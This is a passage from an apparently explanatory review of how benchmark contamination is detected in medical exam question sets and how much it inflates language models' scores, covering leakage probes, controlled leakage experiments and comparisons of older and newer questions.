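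Naming the benchmark in the prompt helps only if the name appeared with the question in training. If a model was trained on a USMLE question from a student forum that never mentioned "MedQA", the named prompt could fail even though the model had learned the question well. An exact match is also a strict standard, and *Time Travel in LLMs* notes that a model may fail to produce a perfect copy even when contamination is certain.

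### Hiding a wrong option

Testset Slot Guessing (TS-Guessing) tests whether a model can fill in a missing wrong answer option. The researcher hides one wrong option, shows the model the stem and the other options, and asks it to write the missing text. Some versions also mark the correct option. An exact match suggests that the model has seen the full question, because the question writer could have chosen many other wrong options. Producing the correct answer is weaker evidence because a model can often work it out.

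Chen and colleagues used TS-Guessing to check MedBullets and JAMA Clinical Challenge when they introduced them, with MedQA for comparison. If newer question sets carry less leakage, models should guess fewer of their hidden options. The opposite happened:

| Question set | Options | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 4 | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| MedBullets | 5 | 8.7% | 4.9% |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | 4 | 10.1% | 7.6% |

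Chen and colleagues treat all of these rates as low and conclude that none of the sets has a contamination problem. They do not discuss the order of the rates, which were highest on JAMA and lowest on MedQA for both models. If TS-Guessing measures exposure, that order is hard to reconcile with the claim that the newer sets are cleaner.

Some of the difference may be due to chance. MedBullets has only 308 questions, and if each rate covers the full set, GPT-4's three-point gap between MedBullets and MedQA is less than two standard errors. The gap between JAMA and MedQA is more than four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

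The number of options could account for part of the MedBullets result. A model has more clues when it predicts a fifth option from four others than when it predicts a fourth from three. But JAMA and this version of MedQA both have four options, so the number of options cannot explain the larger gap.

A model may have seen JAMA cases in training, since many of them are older than MedQA. Full access to the journal usually requires a subscription, which makes this less likely.

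The dates suggest that exposure does not explain the MedBullets results. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the training cutoff for the GPT-4 version tested, and the earliest MedBullets posts in the set are from April 2022. Meta gave December 2023 for Llama 3 70B, so that model could have trained on nearly all of them. Yet GPT-4 correctly guessed 8.7% of the hidden options, and Llama 3 only 4.9%. Unless the questions circulated well before they were posted, GPT-4 was mostly inferring the missing options and was better at it than Llama 3.

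Some options are easy to infer. Chen and colleagues print a JAMA case whose options are all fungal infections: chromoblastomycosis, hyalohyphomycosis, blastomycosis and phaeohyphomycosis. Given three of these, a model with enough medical knowledge has few likely candidates for the fourth. The options in JAMA cases are often diagnoses, and the name of a disease is easier to match exactly than a sentence about what to do next.

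The MedQA rate may also be too low. The four-option version lacks one of the original wrong options, so a model that remembers all five might give the deleted option when asked for the missing one, and the test would mark it wrong. In the extreme case, where every GPT-4 success came from memory of the five-option version and the model chose at random between the deleted option and the expected one, its true rate would be about 11%, slightly above its rate on JAMA. There is no evidence that this happened, but the possibility means that the comparison between the two rates can support only weak conclusions.

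On balance, inference explains these results better than exposure does. The results don't show whether the newer sets leaked more or less than MedQA.

The same problem affects any set with options that are close in meaning. In the MedDDx question with the options ADH1A, ADH1B, ADH1C and ADH4, a model given all but ADH1B can complete the series without having been trained on the question. TS-Guessing would probably show high exposure on MedDDx even for a model whose training ended before the set existed. A fair test would include such a model for comparison, or replace some distractors with new ones of the same kind and check whether the tested model guesses those just as often.

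New question sets do not always have higher guessing rates. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) ran TS-Guessing on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed the hidden option correctly far less often in newly generated questions on machine learning and finance than in older benchmarks on similar subjects. The paper presents this as evidence that the new questions resist contamination. That may be right, but the new distractors may also have been harder to predict, and the model saw only the options before the hidden one.

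Reddy M and Karmakar show how much the result can depend on what counts as a success. They ran two versions of the probe on 513 MMLU questions that they had also searched for on the web. One version hid a wrong option and counted a guess as a success if at least half its tokens matched. The other hid a long word in the stem. Averaged over six models, at least one version flagged 72.5% of the questions, while the web search flagged 13.8%. Exact matches on the hidden option averaged 14.2%.

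The high figure could arise without memorisation, because a language model doesn't guess words at random. Anyone who reads English can fill in many missing words from the rest of a sentence, and half of an option's tokens may be words that also appear in the other options. The paper attributes the figure to memorisation on the grounds that a random guess from the vocabulary would almost never be right. DeepSeek-R1 partly matched 76.6% of the hidden options but matched none exactly, and it recovered none of the hidden words. A fault in how the scoring handled that model's output seems more likely than the paper's explanation, "distributed memorization", because the other five models recovered at least half of the hidden words.

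### Picking out the original

The last probe tests whether a model can recognize a question's original wording. Another model writes several paraphrases of the question, and the model under test has to pick the original from among them. Since the tested model doesn't have to reproduce any text, this probe could detect a weaker memory than MELD can.

*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) used a version called the Data Contamination Quiz on Polish specialist exams from 2023 to 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the paraphrases. The quiz estimates each model's contamination as a range, from a minimum that corrects for chance and bias to a maximum based on raw accuracy. On text-only questions, the range was 11.3% to 11.5% for Qwen3.6-27B, 17.4% to 22.9% for GPT-5.4-nano and 16.9% to 27.1% for LLaVA-Bielik, a Polish model.

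Pokrywka and colleagues call these levels negligible. The upper figures support this, since they are close to what guessing among four or five choices would give. The lower figures support it less well, because a chance-corrected minimum of 17% is not obviously negligible. Pokrywka and colleagues also warn that the standard prompt names the dataset, which may provide less signal for a new dataset without an established name.

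A model that hasn't seen the questions can still pass the quiz if the paraphrases sound unnatural, or if it can tell an examiner's writing from another model's. It can also fail after seeing them if it remembers the topic and the correct answer but not the wording. Because a model may favour whichever choice comes first, careful versions of the quiz change the order of the choices.

### How far to trust a result

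The best way to measure a probe's error rate is to test it on models whose training data is known. Zarzecki and colleagues did this in 2026 for three newer methods that judge a whole dataset at once. LLM Dataset Inference combines many weak signals of training exposure, such as perplexity, and tests whether they are stronger for the suspect questions than for similar questions outside the model's training data. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates artificial text for that comparison. CoDeC puts another example from the same dataset before each question. If the example doesn't make the question more predictable, the model may have been trained on the dataset.

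Across 335 trials, the methods gave the right answer in 201, or 60%. LLM Dataset Inference did well under favourable conditions, with 28 of 32 correct on samples from the Pile, but it did worse on real benchmarks. It wrongly classified the training portions of MMLU and the reading benchmark DROP as part of the training data for all three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is published. These false positives probably occurred because the benchmarks' training and test portions differed in style or difficulty.

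In the medical trials, LLM Dataset Inference produced false negatives rather than false positives. Zarzecki and colleagues tested seven medical models on MedQA and MedMCQA, treating the training portion of each set as seen and the test portion as unseen. Across the 14 pairs of model and dataset, the method correctly classified every test portion as unseen but detected only four training portions, all from MedMCQA. It missed the MedQA training portion for every model, including those in the Meerkat family.

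In the medical trials, 10 of the method's 24 negative results were wrong. Someone who began with even odds that a model had trained on a given portion would still have to put the probability at about 42% after a negative result. Positive results were much more informative, since all four were right, but the OLMo 2 results show that this does not hold everywhere.

The study did not test MELD, TS-Guessing or the paraphrase quiz, so the 60% does not apply to them, and they may do better or worse. They still need two controls. Testing a model that has certainly seen the questions shows whether the probe can detect exposure, and testing one that certainly has not shows how often the probe gives a false positive.

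A negative result also has limits that better statistics would not remove. Most probes test whether a model remembers a question's wording, but a model can remember the answer without the wording, for example if it learned the question from a translation or a student's summary. And a result applies only to the model tested. Chen and colleagues found low rates for GPT-4 and Llama 3, but that finding doesn't cover models that later trained on MedBullets.

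Using several probes helps less than it seems to, because they can all miss the same kind of contamination. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* applied Min-K% Prob, the order test and TS-Guessing to 14 models on four benchmarks, to find model-benchmark pairs it could treat as uncontaminated. All three probes depend on the model having memorized the published text, so they could all miss training on a paraphrase. The researchers ran no probes on a fifth benchmark, RepliQA. Its content is invented, and they judged it too recent for any of the models to have trained on it. That is a stronger argument against contamination than three negative probe results, because it doesn't depend on what a model can recite.

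## How to tell whether exposure raised the score

Even a perfect leakage probe would show only which questions a model had met in training, and the model might have answered many of those correctly anyway. The quantity of interest is the number of answers that would have been wrong without the exposure:

rise in score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*yᵢ* − *yᵢ*\*)

Here *yᵢ* is 1 if the model answers question *i* correctly and 0 otherwise, and *yᵢ*\* is the same for an otherwise identical model that never trained on the test questions. Suppose 30% of the test questions were in a model's training data. Exposure can add at most 3 percentage points to the model's score if it would have answered 90% of those questions correctly without training on them, and at most 18 if it would have answered only 40% correctly.

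Nobody can observe *yᵢ*\* for a commercial model, because the developer has no unexposed version to compare. Researchers either estimate it by comparing groups of questions or train exposed and unexposed versions of a smaller model.

### Splitting the questions

The easier approach sorts questions by some sign of exposure and compares accuracy between the groups. Developers can look for this sign in their own training data. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced Google's Med-PaLM 2, counted a question as overlapping if the training corpus contained its whole text or at least 512 consecutive characters of it. The search ignored the answer options, so a question counted even if the corpus held no answer to it. Including such questions in the exposed group would tend to make any effect of exposure look smaller.

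Leaked questions may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to exposure. *AI chatbots show promise but limitations on UK medical exam questions* looked for its questions in C4, a public collection of web text, and on Google. All seven questions found in C4 were about obstetrics and gynaecology, and 12 of the 18 that Google dated to before 2022 were about ophthalmology. If a model did better on the leaked questions, it might just be better at those specialties.

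Difficulty causes more trouble than specialty, because it affects almost every sign of exposure. Easy questions tend to be about common diseases and standard textbook associations, so they are easier to complete, recognise or reconstruct as well as to answer. A model that has never seen any of 200 test questions might answer 95% of the 100 easy ones and 75% of the 100 hard ones correctly, and pass a leakage probe on 30 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones by good guessing. If passing the probe is unrelated to answering correctly among questions of the same difficulty, the model's accuracy will be 90% on the questions where it passed and about 84% on the rest, a gap of six points even though it has memorised none of them.

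An independent measure of difficulty would let researchers compare exposed and unexposed questions that are equally hard. For *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, the exam authority supplied figures on how difficult students had found each question. Matching questions on such figures would be imperfect, since models and students don't always struggle with the same ones.

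Researchers can also run the same analysis on a model that could not have been exposed. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, did this with models that answer questions about medical images. Two of their four leakage detectors gave the same apparent sign of leakage for BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model that is very unlikely to have trained on medical question sets, so they concluded that neither detector is reliable on its own. Another detector found that up to 19.8% of the images in one benchmark closely resembled figures from medical journals. Xu and colleagues inspected the 20 images that met the strictest criteria and found that nearly all the matches were similar scans of different patients. The overlap also had no measurable effect on the probability the models assigned to the correct answer.

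### Rebuilding a question from its options

Nananukul and Kejriwal made the most detailed attempt to connect exposure with accuracy on medical exams, using a reconstruction task with 2,576 questions. They showed each model the four options of a hidden question, told it whether the question came from a licensing or an entrance exam, and asked it to write the question in minimal form without inventing details about the patient. A judge model accepted the attempt if it tested the same knowledge as the original. Nananukul and Kejriwal reasoned that a model seeing the options for the first time would have little to work from.

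For each model, they then compared accuracy on the questions it had rebuilt with accuracy on those it had not. The table shows five of the twelve models and the mean, in per cent.

| Model | Questions rebuilt | Accuracy with options: rebuilt | Not rebuilt | Accuracy without options: rebuilt | Not rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8 | 94.0 | 88.0 | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9 | 93.2 | 88.6 | 74.0 | 63.1 |
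| MedGemma 27B | 17.9 | 92.8 | 84.6 | 62.3 | 45.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15.5 | 87.2 | 75.6 | 66.8 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3 | 74.5 | 61.6 | 43.1 | 28.8 |
| Mean of twelve | 18.0 | 88.4 | 81.0 | 62.9 | 48.4 |

Every model was more accurate on the questions it had rebuilt, by an average of 7.4 points. Models that rebuilt more questions also scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.87. Memorization could produce both patterns, but so could ability, if stronger models are better both at answering questions and at guessing a question from its answer options.

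Accuracy fell on both rebuilt and other questions when the models had to answer without options, and the gap between the two groups roughly doubled, to 14.5 percentage points. This looks like a sign of memory, since a remembered answer should help most when there are no options, but Nananukul and Kejriwal caution that the doubling does not hold on the odds scale. With options, the models gave about 7.6 right answers for every wrong one on rebuilt questions and 4.3 on the others. Without options, they gave about 1.7 and 0.94. The ratio between the two groups is about 1.8 both times. Multiple-choice accuracy was already close to its ceiling, which left less room for a gap in percentage points.

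They conclude that familiarity contributes "at the margin", mainly because models both rebuilt and correctly answered between 6.9% and 25.2% of all questions, but correctly answered between 55.9% and 71.0% without being able to rebuild them. This supports their conclusion only if a model that can't rebuild a question doesn't remember it. A model could have learned to produce the answer from the stem without being able to produce the stem from the options.

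Another comparison used questions that a developer's larger model got right and its smaller model got wrong. The larger models rebuilt these less often than their other questions, by 6.5 points on average, which suggests that their advantage does not come from memory. But questions the smaller model gets wrong are harder than average, and harder questions are probably also harder to rebuild. Difficulty, which can create a false sign of memory in other comparisons, could therefore hide a real one here.

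### Checking whether the rebuilt questions were remembered

To see whether models were remembering questions or inferring them, Nananukul and Kejriwal took 120 accepted reconstructions, ten from each model, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rate them in two independent runs. In both runs, Claude judged that 107 could have been inferred from the options and standard textbook knowledge. This is plausible because options that include mutations in SOD1 and SMN1 already point to a disease of the motor nerves. Claude also judged in both runs that ten of the 120 did not test the same thing as the original. It found no reconstruction that reproduced a distinctive detail in either run, but the instruction to write a minimal question made such details unlikely to appear.

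A second control was guided completion, which tests whether naming the dataset helps a model finish a question. It covered 180 questions of at least 30 words. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average overlap with the real ending was 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without it. Near-verbatim completions were rare, at 10 with the name and 4 without it, out of 2,160. Models that rebuilt more questions did not benefit more from the name. This is good evidence against widespread recitation of the questions, but not against models having memorized only the answers.

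The most informative control compares different models on the same question. Suppose four of the twelve models rebuilt a particular question and eight did not. If three of the four and six of the eight answered it correctly, both groups were right 75% of the time and rebuilding made no difference. Difficulty can't produce a gap as it did before, because all twelve models faced the same question. Conditional logistic regression combines these comparisons across many questions. Questions that every model answered correctly, or that every model missed, drop out because they offer no contrast.

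With the question held constant, the association disappeared. The odds of a correct answer were 7% higher for models that had rebuilt the question (odds ratio 1.07, where 1 means no association; *p* = .43). If rebuilding were unrelated to accuracy, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 43% of the time. The *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.3 for the odds ratio, so a small benefit is still possible. Stronger models both rebuild more questions and answer more questions correctly, so differences in ability would, if anything, raise the ratio.

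Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from differences between the questions, not from what a particular model has memorized about them. Those differences may include shared exposure as well as difficulty, because MedQA is public and all the developers may have trained on the same copies of it. If a question had leaked to all twelve models, comparing them could not reveal how much the leak had helped. The regression removes the effect of shared exposure along with that of difficulty.

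### When accuracy falls but reasoning scores do not

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy and reasoning separately. Its benchmark, MedThink-Bench, has 500 difficult questions from ten public sets, including MedQA, MedBullets and MedXpertQA. Medical experts wrote out the reasoning steps for each question, and a judge model counted how many of those steps appeared in the tested model's explanation. The questions could have leaked into training data, but the experts wrote the steps specially for the benchmark.

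Zhou and colleagues tested for leakage by checking whether a model repeats itself. For each question, they had the model produce one answer with random variation turned off and 50 with it turned on. They flagged the question if at least one of the 50 was almost identical to the first answer. They flagged 25.2% of the questions for MedGemma-27B, 11.8% for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.4% for GPT-4o and none for HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, another medical model.

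They then retested the models on 200 questions without signs of leakage. Reasoning scores hardly changed, but answer accuracy "declined notably" in a few models, including MedGemma-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The article's text gives no figure for the fall, and a small one could be due to chance. MedGemma-27B answered 38.4% of the full set of 500 questions correctly, and its accuracy on a random 200 of them could easily be five points higher or lower.

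If the fall is larger than that, leakage is one explanation. A model that had memorised answers without the reasoning behind them would lose accuracy on clean questions while its reasoning score stayed the same. But a model may repeat itself because a question is easy for it. Removing those questions would lower its accuracy even if none had leaked, and the models with the most flagged questions would lose the most.

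The stable reasoning scores do not show whether leakage raised accuracy, because the two measures were only moderately correlated. MedGemma-27B had the best reasoning score of the twelve models despite its low accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 had the best accuracy, at 69.2%, and a lower reasoning score. MedThink-Bench gives some reason to suspect that leakage raised two models' answer scores, but it does not establish how much of the fall came from leakage.

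### Training on the test on purpose

Deliberate leakage gives a clearer answer because the researcher controls which questions the model sees. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tests models on clinical consultations, with 30% of the cases released and the rest kept private. To see what leakage would look like, the researchers trained MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, four times over on 330 released examples. The model then scored almost perfectly on the released cases and clearly lower on the private ones.

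This is close to a worst case, because the training was designed to exploit the released cases. Accidental leakage is more likely to involve a few copies of a question scattered through a huge amount of other text. *Hubble* (2025) imitates this with pairs of language models. Both models train on the same ordinary text, but one also receives randomly chosen questions from general benchmarks, repeated up to 256 times. On three benchmarks, accuracy rose after a single copy. The models mostly did no better on test questions that the researchers held back, so they had memorised particular questions without getting better at the task.

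Adding paraphrases of MMLU questions to the training text did not help the *Hubble* model answer the originals, although in earlier work reviewed in *FictionalQA*, training on rephrased questions could inflate scores. The reason for the difference is unclear. The *Hubble* researchers suspect that a model trained on text containing a handful of test questions only memorises them and does not get better at the task.

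In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used a pair of eight-billion-parameter Hubble models to estimate the effect of exposure on a whole test. They simulated MMLU tests of 500 questions in which 30% had leaked, and compared the exposed model's score with what the unexposed model would have scored. They also tried giving less weight to questions that the exposed model seemed to have memorised, rather than dropping them entirely. The table shows the typical error in percentage points.

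| Leaked questions | Copies of each | Error with no correction | Error after down-weighting suspected leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Random | 16 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Random | 64 or 256 | 13.1 | 6.4 |
| Easy | 64 or 256 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Medium | 64 or 256 | 10.3 | 4.1 |
| Hard | 64 or 256 | 29.2 | 22.3 |

Only 30% of the questions had leaked, so leakage could raise the score by at most 30 points. Heavy leakage of hard questions raised it by almost that much, because the unexposed model got nearly all of them wrong and the exposed model got them right. Heavy leakage of easy questions made almost no difference. The effect of leaking a given number of questions therefore depends on how many of them the model would have answered correctly without exposure.

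The last column shows why a "clean" subset can mislead. If the leaked questions are the hard ones, removing them makes the test too easy, and the score stays far too high. Removing leaked questions that are easy makes the test too hard, and the corrected score is then less accurate than the uncorrected one. MedThink-Bench's 200 clean questions could have either problem.

Wei and colleagues got better results in most cases by also using another model to help predict whether the exposed model would have answered each suspect question correctly without the leak. The error was still about 15 points when the hard questions had leaked. The method also needs the developer's cooperation because it relies on "spiking", which means planting some test questions in the training data at known rates to learn what memorisation looks like in that model. As few as ten planted examples were enough to calibrate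 the memorisation estimate.

Other experiments used more concentrated training:

- *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) added three copies of six maths and science benchmarks to the training data of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a version trained on a similar amount of clean data. A version trained on far more clean data reached 61.2%, so good training was worth more than leakage.
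- *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* reports that intensive training on the test questions raised one model's accuracy by 6.5 points on MMLU, 22.0 on the maths benchmark GSM8K and 32.6 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

### The likely size for current models

None of these experiments planted MedQA questions in a large model, so any estimate of how much exposure raised the leading models' scores on medical exams is an inference. The reconstruction results allow a rough estimate. Qwen 3.7 Plus answered 89.6% of all the questions correctly and 88.0% of those it could not rebuild. If its higher accuracy on rebuilt questions were entirely due to exposure, exposure would have added about 1.6 points to its score. The same calculation gives roughly 1 to 2 points for each of the twelve models.

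That estimate is too high if difficulty explains part of the gap, as the regression suggests, and too low if the models have also memorized answers to questions they can't reconstruct. The *Hubble* results are somewhat reassuring about the second possibility, because the leaks that were hardest to detect also raised scores the least. When the training data contained a single copy of the test questions, the best standard probe Wei and colleagues tried was only slightly better than chance on MMLU, and the error in the score was under two points. But the models were small by current standards, and larger ones may retain more from one copy.

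The evidence suggests that exposure raised the leading general-purpose models' scores on the standard exam sets only slightly, probably by no more than a few points. Even that could change their ranking, since the top four models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests are within one point of each other on MedQA. Exposure could account for most of a score above 90% only if the models had memorised far more than any of these tests detected.

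Larger effects are more plausible for small models and for medical models trained heavily on exam questions. Small models get more questions wrong without help, so memorised answers can correct more errors, and the MedGemma experiment shows how quickly such a model can learn a test. Leaks can also inflate scores more on difficult question sets, though hard questions may be less likely to leak. A model that would otherwise score 25% on MedXpertQA can gain much more from leaked answers than one that would otherwise score 90% on MedQA.

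## How to compare scores on older and newer questions

Publication dates offer another way to estimate the effect of exposure. If leaked questions raised a model's score, it should do worse on questions written after its training cutoff than on older ones of the same kind. A careful comparison has four steps:

1. Fix the model's training cutoff. If the date is approximate, leave out questions from the months on either side of it.
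2. Split the questions by when they first appeared anywhere, which may be earlier than the date of the question set.
3. Match the older and newer questions on exam, specialty, length, number of options and, where figures exist, how many human candidates got them right.
4. Give the model both groups with the same prompt and compare its accuracy.

Matching is the hardest step, and most published comparisons leave it out.

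### What a raw drop can mean

Suppose a model answers 84% of 500 older questions correctly and 74% of 500 newer ones. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a ten-point drop with that many questions. Leakage could explain it, but the newer questions may also be harder or depend on newer facts, as with the later cases in *LiveMedBench*.

Question difficulty can change within a month. In *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) turned recent case reports into series of multiple-choice questions and scored nine models on separate sets from July and August 2025. All nine did worse on the August set, by a similar 2.5 to 2.8 points, even though their July scores ranged from 10.5% to 36.8%. One month is unlikely to have changed what so many models had seen in training, so the August cases were probably harder.

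### Subtracting the change in difficulty

Difference-in-differences, a method that economists use to judge the effects of policies, can remove a shift like this. It needs a comparison model, or a group of people, for whom the older and newer questions are equally new or equally old. Their drop estimates how much harder the newer questions are, and the researcher subtracts it from the drop of the model being tested:

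effect of exposure ≈ (*A*_old − *A*_new) − (*B*_old − *B*_new)

Here *A* is the accuracy of the tested model, whose cutoff falls between the two groups of questions, and *B* is the accuracy of the comparison. In this invented example, the comparison model's cutoff is earlier than both groups:

| | Older questions | Newer questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 84% | 74% | 10 points |
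| Comparison model | 71% | 64% | 7 points |
| Difference | | | 3 points |

Seven of the ten points disappear, and the remaining three could be due to chance, because their standard error is about three to four points with 500 questions in each group. Detecting a three-point effect reliably would take several thousand questions in each group, more than most medical test sets contain.

The method assumes that, without exposure, both models would have lost the same number of points. This assumption is more plausible if the models have similar accuracy. A model that scores 95% on the older questions may lose few points on a harder set simply because it knows most of the answers, while a weaker model loses many.

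Human candidates make a good comparison if the same people answer both groups of questions. Results from successive exam years are less useful, because a different class of students sits each exam. Students who practise on past papers have also seen the older questions.

Even a well-chosen comparison does not separate leakage from exposure to the underlying facts, because the model may have seen neither the newer questions nor the facts behind them in training. A researcher who wants to isolate leakage should restrict the newer questions to those that depend on long-established facts.

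### The gap between MedQA and MedBullets

The best-known gap of this kind in medicine is between MedQA and MedBullets. In 2024, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 78.6% on MedQA and 66.2% on MedBullets, using the four-option version of each. They first checked whether the mix of exams explained the gap. MedQA's test set has 679 questions from Step 1 of the US licensing exam, which mostly tests textbook knowledge, and 594 from Steps 2 and 3, which are more clinical. MedBullets has only Step 2 and 3 questions. But GPT-4 scored 77.8% on MedQA's Step 1 questions and 79.6% on its Step 2 and 3 questions, so comparing only Steps 2 and 3 widens the gap from 12.4 to 13.4 points.

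That rules out the mix of steps, but two sets of Step 2 questions can still differ in difficulty. Chen and colleagues also tested Llama 3 70B, which, unlike GPT-4, could have trained on most of MedBullets as well as MedQA. Researchers can therefore check the effect of recency by comparing its drop with GPT-4's.

The table also includes the three models from Nananukul and Kejriwal's 2026 tests whose MedQA scores were closest to GPT-4's score with step-by-step reasoning. All three came out in 2025, well after the last MedBullets question. Scores are in per cent, and the drops are calculated from unrounded figures.

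| Model | MedQA | MedBullets | Drop | MedBullets new to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering directly | 78.6 | 66.2 | 12.4 | Yes |
| Llama 3 70B, answering directly | 76.7 | 68.5 | 8.2 | Mostly not |
| GPT-4, step by step | 82.6 | 68.8 | 13.8 | Yes |
| Llama 3 70B, step by step | 78.8 | 67.2 | 11.6 | Mostly not |
| MedGemma 4B | 85.5 | 69.3 | 16.2 | Probably not |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.3 | 72.3 | 13.0 | Probably not |
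| Ministral 8B | 77.4 | 63.0 | 14.3 | Probably not |

Subtracting Llama 3's drop from GPT-4's leaves a difference of 4.2 points when the models answered directly and 2.2 when they reasoned step by step. With only 308 MedBullets questions, the standard error is again about three to four points, so both estimates are compatible with either no effect of exposure or a moderate one.

Newer models give a clearer indication of whether leaked questions explain the gap. The three newer models scored an average of 14.5 points lower on MedBullets than on MedQA, a slightly larger drop than GPT-4's, even though MedBullets had been public for years by then. If GPT-4 did worse on MedBullets mainly because only MedQA had leaked, the gap should have narrowed. Across all twelve main models in the 2026 tests, the gap averaged 7.7 points for the larger models and 12.3 for the smaller ones. The larger models'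 gap was smaller mostly because their scores were closer to 100%, which left less room for a difference in points. In both groups, the odds of a correct answer on MedBullets were a little under half the odds on MedQA, as we would expect if MedBullets questions were harder for all models.

MedBullets is public, but models may have seen it less often than MedQA, which is older and more widely used. The available signs of exposure do not differ much, though. The twelve models rebuilt an average of 20.0% of MedQA questions and 20.1% of MedBullets questions from the options alone. In 2024, the models tested with TS-Guessing filled in more hidden options on MedBullets than on MedQA. Both are weak measures of exposure, but neither suggests that MedQA had leaked much more.

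The answer options do not seem to be the cause either. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed them, the average gap between the sets narrowed only slightly, from 10.0 points to 9.7. MedBullets must therefore be harder mainly because of its cases or the questions asked about them.

Difficulty is therefore the better explanation for most of the gap, although leakage may account for a few points. Comparing human scores would help settle the matter, but none have been published for MedBullets. Another good test would be to compare the MedBullets questions with the older ones from the same platform that are already in MedQA, since the publisher and question style would stay roughly the same while the date changed.

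### Question sets with a date on every case

MedQA and MedBullets are separate collections, so they differ in more than age. A collection that keeps adding questions from the same sources should allow a cleaner comparison.

*LiveMedBench* gathers new cases every week from four online medical communities, two in English and two in Chinese. It has 2,756 cases posted since January 2023. Models answer in free text, and a grading model checks each answer against a list of points drawn from a verified physician's reply. The score is the share of available marks earned. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%.

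Of the 38 models tested, 32 scored lower on cases posted after the model's cutoff than on the full set. Kimi-K2 fell the most, by 3.99 points. This comparison understates the gap between older and newer cases, because the full set includes the newer ones. If half the cases came after a model's cutoff, a four-point fall would mean an eight-point gap.

The paper presents these falls as confirmation of widespread contamination, which goes too far. All the models were tested on the same pool of cases, so if the recent cases happened to be harder, most of the scores would fall together. That makes 32 out of 38 much weaker evidence than 32 independent results would be. A case from mid-2024 is old for some of the models and new for others, so a better analysis could compare those two groups on the same cases, which would remove much of the effect of difficulty.

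*LiveMedBench* also tested six models on cases from January 2026, with and without retrieved medical text. Qwen3-14B scored 15.5% on the full set, 8.7% on the January cases, and 15.5% on the January cases with retrieval. GPT-5.2 fell from 39.2% to 36.8%, then rose to 37.2% with retrieval. The paper takes these recoveries as a sign that missing knowledge caused part of the fall. That is plausible, but the comparison does not include retrieval on older cases, where it might have helped just as much.

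*LiveClin* reports a larger fall. In a pilot study, GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on cases from before its cutoff and nearly ten points lower on later ones. The scoring magnifies the difference, because a case counts only if the model answers all of its questions correctly, and cases average 4.7 questions. If mistakes were spread evenly, accuracy on individual questions would have fallen from about 84% to 80%. The 45.0% also appears to be GPT-5's best result on older cases, not its average.

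Since a model wrote the *LiveClin* questions from case reports, GPT-5 could not have seen the questions in training. But it may have been trained on some of the older reports, including the diagnosis and what happened to the patient, which would help it far more than a textbook chapter on the same disease. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in scores to both contamination and outdated knowledge, and their design cannot separate the two. They also tested physicians on 100 cases, but only from the current set, so the fall cannot be adjusted for any change in physicians' scores between older and newer cases.

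### Fourteen years of one exam

Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built *PersianMedQA* from 20,785 questions in Iran's national residency and pre-residency exams from 2011 to 2024. The same official body set all the exams, so questions from different years are easier to compare than questions from unrelated sources. Accuracy stayed steady through the 2023 and 2024 exams, which, according to the paper, came after the training cutoffs of most of the models tested. The team concludes that the questions were probably not in the models' training data.

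Two other checks weakly support this. The questions came from official PDF files that web crawlers could not easily reach, and exact searches for a sample of fewer than 50 questions found few copies online.

The yearly results also dip in 2020 and 2021. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues suggest that examiners set harder questions during the pandemic because students had more time to study. If so, the difficulty of this exam can vary enough to affect the models' scores. A slightly easier exam in 2023 or 2024 could then have hidden a drop in scores caused by leakage. Pass rates or average marks for each year's candidates would help to check this, as long as the candidates' ability had not changed too.

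*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two best models on the Persian questions. Every exam in the collection predates that cutoff, so steady accuracy would not show whether the model had seen them. The model could still be a useful comparison for one with an earlier cutoff.

Outside medicine, too, scores often hold steady or rise on newer questions. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, found that 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions from after their cutoff as on earlier ones. But recent models had very few newer questions, and GPT-5.4 had only three. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) found no significant difference between scores on weekly puzzles from before and after December 2024 (*p* = 0.129), which doesn't rule one out. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language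 Models* (2024) notes that models sometimes do better on coding problems from after their cutoff, which makes it harder to use dates as a test for contamination.

### How rewording can hide a drop

*Test of Time* shows that the form of the questions can determine whether scores drop after a model's training cutoff. The study used a model to write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. On average, eight models scored 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. The study also made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of the same kind of papers. Three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower after their cutoffs on one set of these questions, and three newer models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on another set.

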